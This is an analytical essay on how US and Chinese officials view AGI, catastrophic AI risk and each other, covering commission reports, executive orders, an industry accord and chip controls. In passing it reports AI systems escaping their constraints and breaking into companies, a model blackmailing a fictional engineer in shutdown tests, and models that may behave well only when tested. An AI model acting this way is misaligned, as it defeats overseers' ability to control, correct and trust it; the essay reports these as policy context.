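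The commissioners also seem to expect little from diplomacy. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, quotes their judgement that Beijing kept up cyber operations against American infrastructure and influence campaigns that used AI while managing relations with Washington. They could still favour talks on AI, since governments often negotiate with rivals they distrust. But a member of Congress who accepted this account would want strong proof of compliance before supporting any limit on American companies.

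The annual reports compare as follows, with the 2021 commission for contrast:

| Report | AGI named | Catastrophic AI risk named | AI talks with China advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 AI commission | Only as a research area | Yes, mainly accidental escalation in a crisis | Yes, on nuclear weapons, crises and science |
| USCC 2024 | Yes, as the top recommendation | Not in the AGI recommendation | Not in the AGI recommendation |
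| USCC 2025 | Not in the public priority recommendations | Not in the public priority recommendations | Not in the public priority recommendations |
| USCC 2026 | Not in the reported recommendations | Reported concerns are data leaks and hacking | None reported |

### What Congress did

Congress did not fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. The closest it came was a clause in the defence act for 2026, passed in December 2025, that ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee has to study AGI, including how China and other adversaries are pursuing it, and how the armed forces might adopt and control very advanced systems. Unlike the 2024 recommendation, the clause covers managing risks as well as keeping up with rivals.

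Private spending may be part of the reason Congress went no further. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, and American companies now spend many times that on AI every year. A legislator could believe everything the commissioners wrote about AGI and still see no need for public funds.

In 2026 congressional committees were mostly interested in Chinese models and Chinese copying. The April hearing at which Chan testified was called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". On 20 November, two days after the USCC's report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released the results of a joint investigation into American dependence on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared these models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after the House intelligence committee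 warned about it in 2012.

The investigators found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative at a competitive price. They also warned that Chinese models could behave in ways that ordinary tests might miss. Safety researchers have a similar worry about any advanced model, which might behave well in testing and badly afterwards. But the committee's first proposal was to build an American alternative, which would help only if the problem were limited to Chinese models.

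### What the reports reveal about leaders

The 2024 recommendation shows that AGI had become a respectable subject among people whom congressional leaders trust. Two years earlier, a bipartisan commission would probably have embarrassed itself by putting AGI first. The recommendation is weaker evidence of what the leaders themselves believe, because commissioners lose nothing by asking Congress to spend money, and a member who thought AGI only somewhat likely could have signed to draw attention to competition with China.

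The commissioners' mandate also limits what we can learn from what they leave out. Congress told the USCC to examine how economic ties with China affect American security, not whether an American laboratory might lose control of its AI. The commissioners would probably write about chips and Chinese models even if they all worried about runaway AI. Their topics also change from year to year, so they may have left out AGI in 2025 only because they had chosen to study manufacturing and space.

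The reports are even weaker evidence about China's leaders. In July 2026 Kuiken led the commission's first visit to China in seven years, and he complained that the delegation did not get many of the meetings it had asked for, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, told the site that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral investigator, and that speaking candidly with its members would be risky for Chinese executives and bring them little benefit. So the commissioners depend heavily on published documents, American witnesses and classified intelligence that outsiders can't check.

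Some commissioners have influence. Trump later gave Helberg a senior post in the State Department, and Randall Schriver, the USCC's chair in 2026, was a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term. Helberg's appointment makes it a little more likely that someone in the administration believes the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. But presidents choose officials for many reasons, and we can't infer Trump's view from one official's opinion in 2024.

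## What US administrations have said and done about AGI and catastrophic risk

By January 2025 some of Joe Biden's senior advisers expected extremely capable AI within a few years. They worried about weapons, hacking and systems that escape control, but the administration required little of AI companies except information. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. For the next year his officials talked mostly about beating China. In 2026 they moved towards testing AI models because some could break into computer systems, but Trump has kept the testing voluntary.

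### The Biden administration

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with familiar harms. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, mentions privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs. But Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make companies report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. They had to report on the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

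The drafters named three abilities that worried them: helping people without expertise to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The order gave officials no power to stop a training run. In March 2024, outside authors commissioned by the State Department warned of an "extinction-level threat", according to OODA Loop's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024). They wanted Congress to make it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, perhaps just above the level of GPT-4. The administration did not take up the idea, but this is only weak evidence that officials thought the danger small, because a divided Congress would almost certainly have refused.

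The AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced in November 2023, also depended on developers' consent. It was part of the government's standards agency, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In the National Security Memorandum of October 2024, Biden asked it to test at least two advanced models within six months, if their developers cooperated. He also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to treat foreign spying on American laboratories as a top priority. An accompanying framework required people to remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

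None of these documents gave a date for AGI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, introduced the memorandum by saying that the government had to prepare for every possibility from a plateau to rapid progress. He sounded more alarmed in January 2025, days before he left office, when he told Axios that the next few years could decide whether AI led to catastrophe. That March, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that he disliked the term AGI but expected systems that would fit it within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency.

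Buchanan had left government by then, so he was not making the forecast to win a budget. But he had helped design the export controls on advanced chips, which look wiser if AGI is near. His forecast is good evidence of what people close to Biden were discussing, but weaker evidence of what Biden thought. In his farewell address, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and mentioned its risks and possibilities. He probably expected enormous change and took the danger seriously, but there is little public sign that he had a view on when AGI would arrive.

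### Trump's first year

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, the third in a series that began with one on AI safety. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Vance was less dismissive in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that May. He said he had read AI 2027, a scenario in which a race between American and Chinese companies can end with AI killing everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it lost control of the technology. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. He would have said so if he thought the danger absurd, so the Paris speech was probably not a full account of his views.

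The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, also addressed the risks of AI. The plan predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, but it did not set AGI as a goal. Its more than 90 measures included research on how advanced models work inside and how to control them, tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures suggest that officials thought a catastrophe was possible.

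David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, was more sceptical. In August 2025 he wrote that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out to be wrong, and nobody close to Trump contradicted him in public.

### Hacking and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with "effectively reshaping" the administration's policy. Officials drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models up to 90 days before sharing them more widely.

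Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, and the White House had invited the heads of the AI companies to the ceremony. He called off the signing that day, saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his post. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted".

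Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order with a 30-day window. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls it his administration's first action to directly confront the security dangers of advanced models. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, and the Treasury runs a clearing house where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and repair them. Trump also specified that the order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

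The government's classified tests cover only hacking. Biden's officials had also asked about biological weapons and models that evade control, and Trump's order did not bring those questions back. The order shows that Trump had come to believe in one kind of catastrophic risk, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, or at least that his officials had persuaded him to act as if he did.

Critics disagreed about how much the order would bind anyone. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing" to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order was voluntary in name only and that officials would use it to gain control over developers. Thierer has a point, since a company that hopes for government contracts will find it awkward to refuse the National Security Agency, though refusing would break no law.

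### What changed over the summer

Between June and September, officials came under pressure from escaped AI agents, warnings from the people who build AI, and voters. The breach of Hugging Face in July was the first of several incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that some researchers warned that people building the technology thought it could kill humans within a decade, and that lawmakers in both parties responded with alarm. In a Quinnipiac poll, 71 percent of Americans wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.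 It is hard to tell which of these pressures influenced Trump most, but the poll came weeks before the midterm elections.

Trump first responded with scorn, writing in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. The remark is good evidence that he did not want new rules, but not that he thought AI was harmless, since he implied that it needed some guardrail.

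#### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four promises. Each company would:

- monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways;
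- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- hire an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

The clause about breaking into systems is a response to the summer's incidents, and it is probably the closest Trump has come to endorsing a commitment about loss of control. But the government has no part in enforcing it, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They wrote only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

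Biden obtained voluntary promises from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, then issued an order that October requiring some disclosure. By 2026 the models were far more capable and AI agents had broken into real companies, yet Trump chose voluntary promises, the weaker approach. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" from its own June order. The firm contrasts this with Illinois, which has required safety audits, and with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would include much of what the companies promised.

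#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, with no background in technology. In the announcement, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America the world leader in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He did not mention accidents, weapons or loss of control.

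The Force's charter, which the *Wall Street Journal* saw, focuses more on danger. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, it directs members to review AI risks and how agencies learn of hacks, breaches and other incidents. Members must then recommend improvements under the government's existing powers, which seems to exclude asking Congress for new ones. Officials told the newspaper that industry would remain primarily responsible for managing risk.

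Clayton has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper role of government, so his report is due around the start of February 2027. Whether he asks for compulsory reporting of incidents inside laboratories will be the most revealing part, because officials can't respond to an escape they don't hear about, and companies have reasons not to report one.

The Justice Department has set up a task force on superintelligence. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. The department also wants to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department's memorandum is about people who misuse AI, which prosecutors know how to handle, and it would help little if a model caused harm that nobody intended.

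### Why "super intelligence" is weak evidence of belief

On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, gives "SI" the same meaning that American law already gives "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* quotes that definition: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The definition is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. A foreign official could still easily misread the order as the first declaration by a great power that machines will surpass people.

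Trump also had other reasons for choosing the word. He already disliked "artificial" in July 2025, when he said at the launch of the Action Plan that he couldn't stand the name, that AI was "genius" and not artificial, and that somebody should change it. At the United Nations in September 2026 he argued that "artificial" falsely suggests the technology is not real, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, presents the change as an attempt to repair AI's poor public reputation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, groups it with his earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake.

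The order's opening section is more ambitious than its definition, stating that AI's abilities "increasingly represent" a new era of super intelligence. But even that section describes systems that amplify human ingenuity, which is different from exceeding it. The president might have chosen the name because he expected machines to outthink people, or because he wanted AI to sound more impressive. The second explanation doesn't require him to hold any unusual beliefs.

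Little else has changed under the new name. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address. Existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Under Marine Corps guidance from October, SI covers the same technologies as before, and the rules on security and responsible use stay the same.

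The order could still make the term SI meaningful, because it gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. If Kratsios limited the term to systems that outperform people, his proposal would be evidence that someone in the White House takes the prospect of such systems seriously.

On 28 November, the day the proposal was due, Trump complained online that the Fox News host Shannon Bream had repeatedly said "artificial". He wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his replacement term mandatory. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that in October he had written that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY!" These posts show that AI has Trump's personal attention, but they are about its name.

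The new term "super intelligence" may cause trouble in negotiations. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that it was already a term of art. An American official who worries about machines far more capable than people now has no separate official word for them. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for "SI incidents", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to justify using it.

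### The split inside the government

Mondaq's account of the June order describes two factions in the administration, one concerned with national security and the other opposed to regulation. The cut from 90 days to 30 was their compromise. Most senior officials share both concerns to some degree, so they are hard to assign to either faction.

Sacks is the clearest opponent of new safeguards. He still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and takes part in Clayton's Force from outside the government. Trump also takes advice from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation. Six days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

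Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most prominent advocate of precaution. He consulted banks while officials were drafting the June order, which put his department in charge of the clearing house for software flaws. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the United States and China expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). But he also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. He seems to fear an attack on the financial system more than an AI system that people can't shut down.

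Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", since being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers, particularly those from adversaries. That argument is sound for dangers such as a Chinese weapon or a foreign hacker, but being first does not protect against accidents, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

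Vance has moved between these positions. In 2025 he said he worried that a pause would give China the lead, but on the day of the accord he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). He is a member of Clayton's Force.

Few, if any, senior administration officials publicly argue for slowing AI development. The people who do are in Congress, the laboratories and the states. Officials in the executive branch mainly disagree about which foreign danger matters more, a Chinese lead in AI or attacks by people who use AI, and both camps can agree that American companies should keep developing it. An agreement with China that only reduced misuse could therefore find support in both camps, but one that limited the size of American models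 would probably find very little.

### What the actions show

Compulsory rules are the best evidence of how dangerous an administration thinks AI is, because companies fight them. Biden's reporting requirement is only weak evidence of concern, since all it required was some paperwork from a handful of companies. Trump removed that requirement, ruled out licensing and issued orders intended to halt state regulation. He kept to this policy in an election year, when most voters wanted stricter guardrails. Since this risked losing votes, he probably does believe that rules would help China, and that this matters more than the accidents they might prevent.

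Testing models is weaker evidence of what an administration believes, because it requires little of the government. Trump could easily have closed Biden's AI Safety Institute, but he kept it. In 2025 his officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft had also agreed to submit models, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). Neither president has publicly ordered a company to stop training a model.

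Spending is a better guide to how much change leaders expect. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the government has announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025. That is at least 500 times the AI Safety Institute's first budget, though the two programmes do very different work. In the order creating the mission, Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The passages quoted in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, are about using AI to speed up scientific discovery, although the newsletter interprets the mission as the start of a race to superintelligence. Genesis is therefore good evidence that Trump expects AI to transform research, but little evidence that he expects AGI.

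Export controls on chips are a way to test whether leaders think AGI is near and decisive. Biden imposed broad controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and justified them mainly by China's military and surveillance, so AGI cannot have been the whole reason. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, his administration went much further, limiting chip sales to most of the world and, for the first time, restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The threshold for those models was 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in the 2023 order. This fits Buchanan's belief that AGI was close, but departing officials can act boldly because their successors have to deal with angry allies and companies.

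Trump's administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. If he had believed that AGI was two years away and that the first country to build it would dominate, selling its main input to his chief rival would have been reckless. Sacks and Huang argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which makes much more sense in a long commercial contest than in a short race to AGI. Trump may also have wanted something to trade for Chinese purchases.

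The H200 sales suggest that Trump did not share Buchanan's expectations at the end of 2025. The November 2026 rules against Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely are evidence to the contrary, but officials have described them as closing a loophole, and they do not stop the sales.

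## What each government believes about the other

Washington has views on when AGI will arrive and on whether Xi expects it soon. The latter is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what another government believes. Such beliefs can cause a race, since a government may race only because it thinks its rival is racing, and the rival may then race in response.

Suppose each of two governments gets 10 if both hold back, 6 if it races, whatever the other does, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A government that sees a 30 percent chance that its rival is racing can expect 7 from holding back, so it holds back. If a mistaken report raises its estimate to 50 percent, it can expect only 5 from holding back, so it races. Its rival would now get 0 from holding back, so it races too. Both get 6 instead of 10, and the first government sees its rival racing, which seems to confirm the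 mistaken report.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to race if the American story that the two countries are racing becomes widely accepted.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people reason about their rivals' beliefs. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* presents a survey experiment on how a country gains a reputation for standing firm in a crisis. Beliefs about the other side's beliefs often accounted for a large part of the effect. The experiment supports only the first step of the argument, because a government that thinks its opponent is determined may back down in a crisis but speed up in a technology race.

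### What American officials claim about China

American officials accuse China of seeking leadership in AI more often than they accuse it of seeking AGI. This worry predates Trump's second term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes *Axios* reporters who spoke privately to Biden's senior advisers and recalled that the advisers calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. The passage is good evidence of what Biden's advisers feared, but not of what China wanted.

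The best-documented claim about China's aims comes from the US intelligence agencies. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that Beijing "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030", according to New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* (2026). Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reports that the agencies had reached almost the same conclusion a year earlier. The 2030 date matches the State Council's 2017 plan, so the claim probably rests partly on that plan, although the agencies also have secret sources. But a country could lead the world in AI with cheap models and heavy use of AI in factories, without building AGI.

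Other claims rest mainly on what Chinese companies do. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the memo and repeated his view that the theft was deliberate (*Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, 2026). Chan told Moolenaar's committee that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. This is strong evidence that Chinese laboratories copied American models, but weaker evidence that Beijing told them to, since a laboratory short of chips has its own reasons to copy.

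Moolenaar's committee also published a report that month on how Chinese organisations obtain foreign chips, tools and models. Its staff wrote that American control of key supplies would determine whether the Party could achieve "durable leadership" in AI. At a hearing, Moolenaar said China would buy what it could and steal the rest "to advance their AI ambitions" (Quaggin, 2026). He inferred China's ambitions from the purchases and thefts.

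The weakest inferences rest on a single product. In July Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race after Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first in a ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites and apps. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he was arguing for light regulation at home. The ranking covered only one kind of programming, and on a broader index in November, Kimi K3's successor was still far behind the best American model.

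The USCC went furthest in 2024, when it proposed a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In March 2026 Luong, a senior analyst at the commission, wrote that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. Specialists dispute that reading. Luong also left open whether China had chosen its approach or adopted it out of necessity. Despite the dispute over the term, Luong's paper shows that the commission had not established the premise of its proposal.

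*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's deliberations are closed to outsiders, so Americans have to infer much of what Chinese leaders believe. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in August, would require annual reports to Congress on China's advanced AI capabilities. These reports could improve estimates of China's progress, but they would be less useful for learning what Xi wants AI for.

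### From AGI to dependence

By November 2026, House leaders were accusing China of trying to make Americans depend on its AI. In the foreword to the joint House report of 20 November, the chairmen of the Homeland Security and China committees wrote that America was racing to build "Super Intelligence" while Beijing used "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. Even if by "Super Intelligence" they meant only AI in general, as Trump's officials now do, their complaint was that China copies and undercuts American companies.

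Chinese documents support this claim better than the one about AGI. The chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making customers reluctant to leave. The chairmen infer the rest from the fact that Chinese developers lose money and keep prices low with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigators also drew on classified briefings and on information from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere.

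The documents are still only suggestive, because most governments want influence for their industries and a few academy researchers do not set policy. The chairmen's theory is also hard to disprove. They see the free release of Chinese models as a way to create dependence, and reports that Beijing may restrict its best models as a sign that the dependence will become expensive, so neither openness nor restriction could reassure them. But the Chinese commerce ministry's proposed ban on exporting strong hacking abilities makes little sense as a way to charge customers more.

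The chairmen and the ministry fear some of the same models. The chairmen warned that an open model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that anyone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But they have mostly responded by trying to keep Chinese models out. Their 12 recommendations include banning them from federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models from its coding platform, Cursor, because of "geopolitical risk".

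### How the Chinese side explains American warnings

Xi made the most authoritative Chinese complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, when he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). China has long made this complaint, and the obvious target is American restrictions on chips. Xi was objecting to how Washington uses security as a justification, but he also warned about losing control of AI in the same speech.

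State media were more hostile in September, after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In an editorial, *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said Washington's restrictions were spreading from chips to software, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The *Global Times*, another state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was milder and criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

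On the day of the *China Daily* editorial, an official Chinese standards body released a new version of the AI safety framework. The framework warns of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and says the technology might develop in ways that humans cannot anticipate or control. Amodei had cited the same danger. *China Daily* itself supported talks with Washington on risks that neither country could manage alone. Officials in Beijing seem to distrust the American executives who give these warnings more than the warnings themselves.

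Another Chinese explanation is that American companies frighten people to sell their products. Chinese media have called the warnings "fear marketing", according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The suspicion has some basis. In June, People's Daily Online's Japanese edition cited a *Wired* report that a group called Build American AI had paid influencers to spread alarm about Chinese AI on TikTok, though that campaign was about China, not about machines escaping control.

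Some Chinese people may accept that Americans sincerely fear AI but think the fear reflects a weak American state. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. China's government showed during the pandemic that it could shut down whole cities, but its police cannot unplug a model running on servers abroad.

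Many Chinese experts believe the warnings. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use American laboratories' findings as evidence in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, blackmailed a fictional engineer in 84 percent of scenarios. They would be unlikely to rely on these results if they thought the companies had invented them for publicity. Chinese officials also reacted to Anthropic's Mythos, which found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month of restricted testing. NDTV reports that they issued warnings about rogue agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would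 require companies to prevent their models from producing malicious code.

The Fudan scholars trust the American government much less than they trust the laboratories' data. They conclude from the repeal of Biden's order and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute that Washington has gone from wanting to stay ahead of China to wanting an "absolute" gap between the two countries.

Chinese officials seem to have said little in public about the USCC's proposal for a Manhattan Project. The closest equivalent is the Fudan report's account of the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in science. Yao and colleagues describe the mission as a sign that AI competition has come to involve whole-nation mobilisation. This exaggerates the mission's scale, since its announced funding is less than 1 percent of projected American AI spending for 2026. But Trump himself compared it to the Manhattan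 Project, so the mistake is easy to understand.

### The commission's visit to China

When Kuiken complained of the USCC delegation's cool reception in China in July 2026, the Chinese news site Guancha called the complaint baffling and the commission hawkish. Beijing had practical reasons to be wary. Denis Simon pointed out that the commission's reports had urged closer scrutiny of China's supply chains, AI development and scientific cooperation. Chinese officials may also have been cautious because Xi was due to visit the United States in September.

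A few weeks later, the commission claimed in a report that China was treating data as a strategic national asset and could gain an advantage in AI from it. The commissioners again relied on visible policy, such as the exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing where companies list their data for sale. Guancha mocked them in a headline for returning from China and demanding that America copy it.

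Each side had reasons for what it did, but the result was bad for both. When Chinese executives avoid the commissioners, the commissioners have to infer more from documents and company behaviour, and when those inferences are hostile, the executives have more reason to stay away.

### Whether export controls make safety appeals less believable

Amodei's essay shows why chip controls can damage a safety appeal. He asked the industry to slow down, but also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and act against Chinese distillation, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Someone who sincerely feared AI might request tighter controls to keep chips from a rival he expected to be careless, but someone who only wanted China to stay behind would request them too. A Chinese official therefore cannot tell from the request which motive is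 behind it, and a slowdown combined with tighter controls would protect the American lead.

Controls have also prompted Chinese actions that Americans then misread. Chan testified that restrictions under Trump and Biden sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and led policymakers to prioritise making their own chips. An American who sees only the resulting chip programme could take it as proof that China had always been determined to dominate AI.

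The chip controls seem to affect Beijing's view of American motives more than its view of the danger from AI, since Chinese regulators adopted the warning about self-improving AI while state media were attacking Amodei. Relaxing the controls did not earn much trust. When Trump allowed sales of H200 chips to China, Yao and colleagues attributed this to lobbying by American companies and thought Washington might tighten the rules again.

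How much credibility the United States should give up for the controls depends on how well they work. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, although Washington tightened controls throughout that period. Other estimates put the gap at six or seven months, and Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term. If they delay China by only a few months, American officials should worry more about the trust they lose by imposing them.

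### Mistakes and disagreements

Available evidence contradicts some of these beliefs. The commission is probably wrong that China is racing to AGI, at least as far as its top leaders are concerned. The *Global Times* made a similar mistake when it claimed that Amodei's essay was meant to uphold Washington's hegemony. A day after the essay appeared, Trump complained of "very negative forces" spreading exaggerated fears and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He would hardly have attacked safety talk if his government had been using it to hold China back. This doesn't settle the motives of the companies, which may be both frightened and eager to keep their lead.

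Other disputes are about facts. Beijing calls the distillation charges "groundless", while the House chairmen cite federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Better evidence could settle that dispute and the one over the size of the American lead, but nobody can yet settle whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage.

Correcting misperceptions would not remove every reason for fear, because some beliefs about what the other side thinks are accurate. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts said that anxiety about China was distorting American policy, and urged Washington to stop seeing AI as winner-takes-all. Trump does see it that way, so a Chinese leader who understood him perfectly might still decide to speed up AI development.

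### What would change their minds

Another speech by Xi is unlikely to change American officials' minds. Binding rules on Chinese laboratories would be more persuasive, particularly if regulators tested models for self-replication and escape and published the results. More openness from the companies would be an easier first step. Only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Concordia AI. For members of Congress who fear dependence, the best evidence would be whether Beijing bases export licences on what a model can do in a cyberattack or on how much money it could earn.

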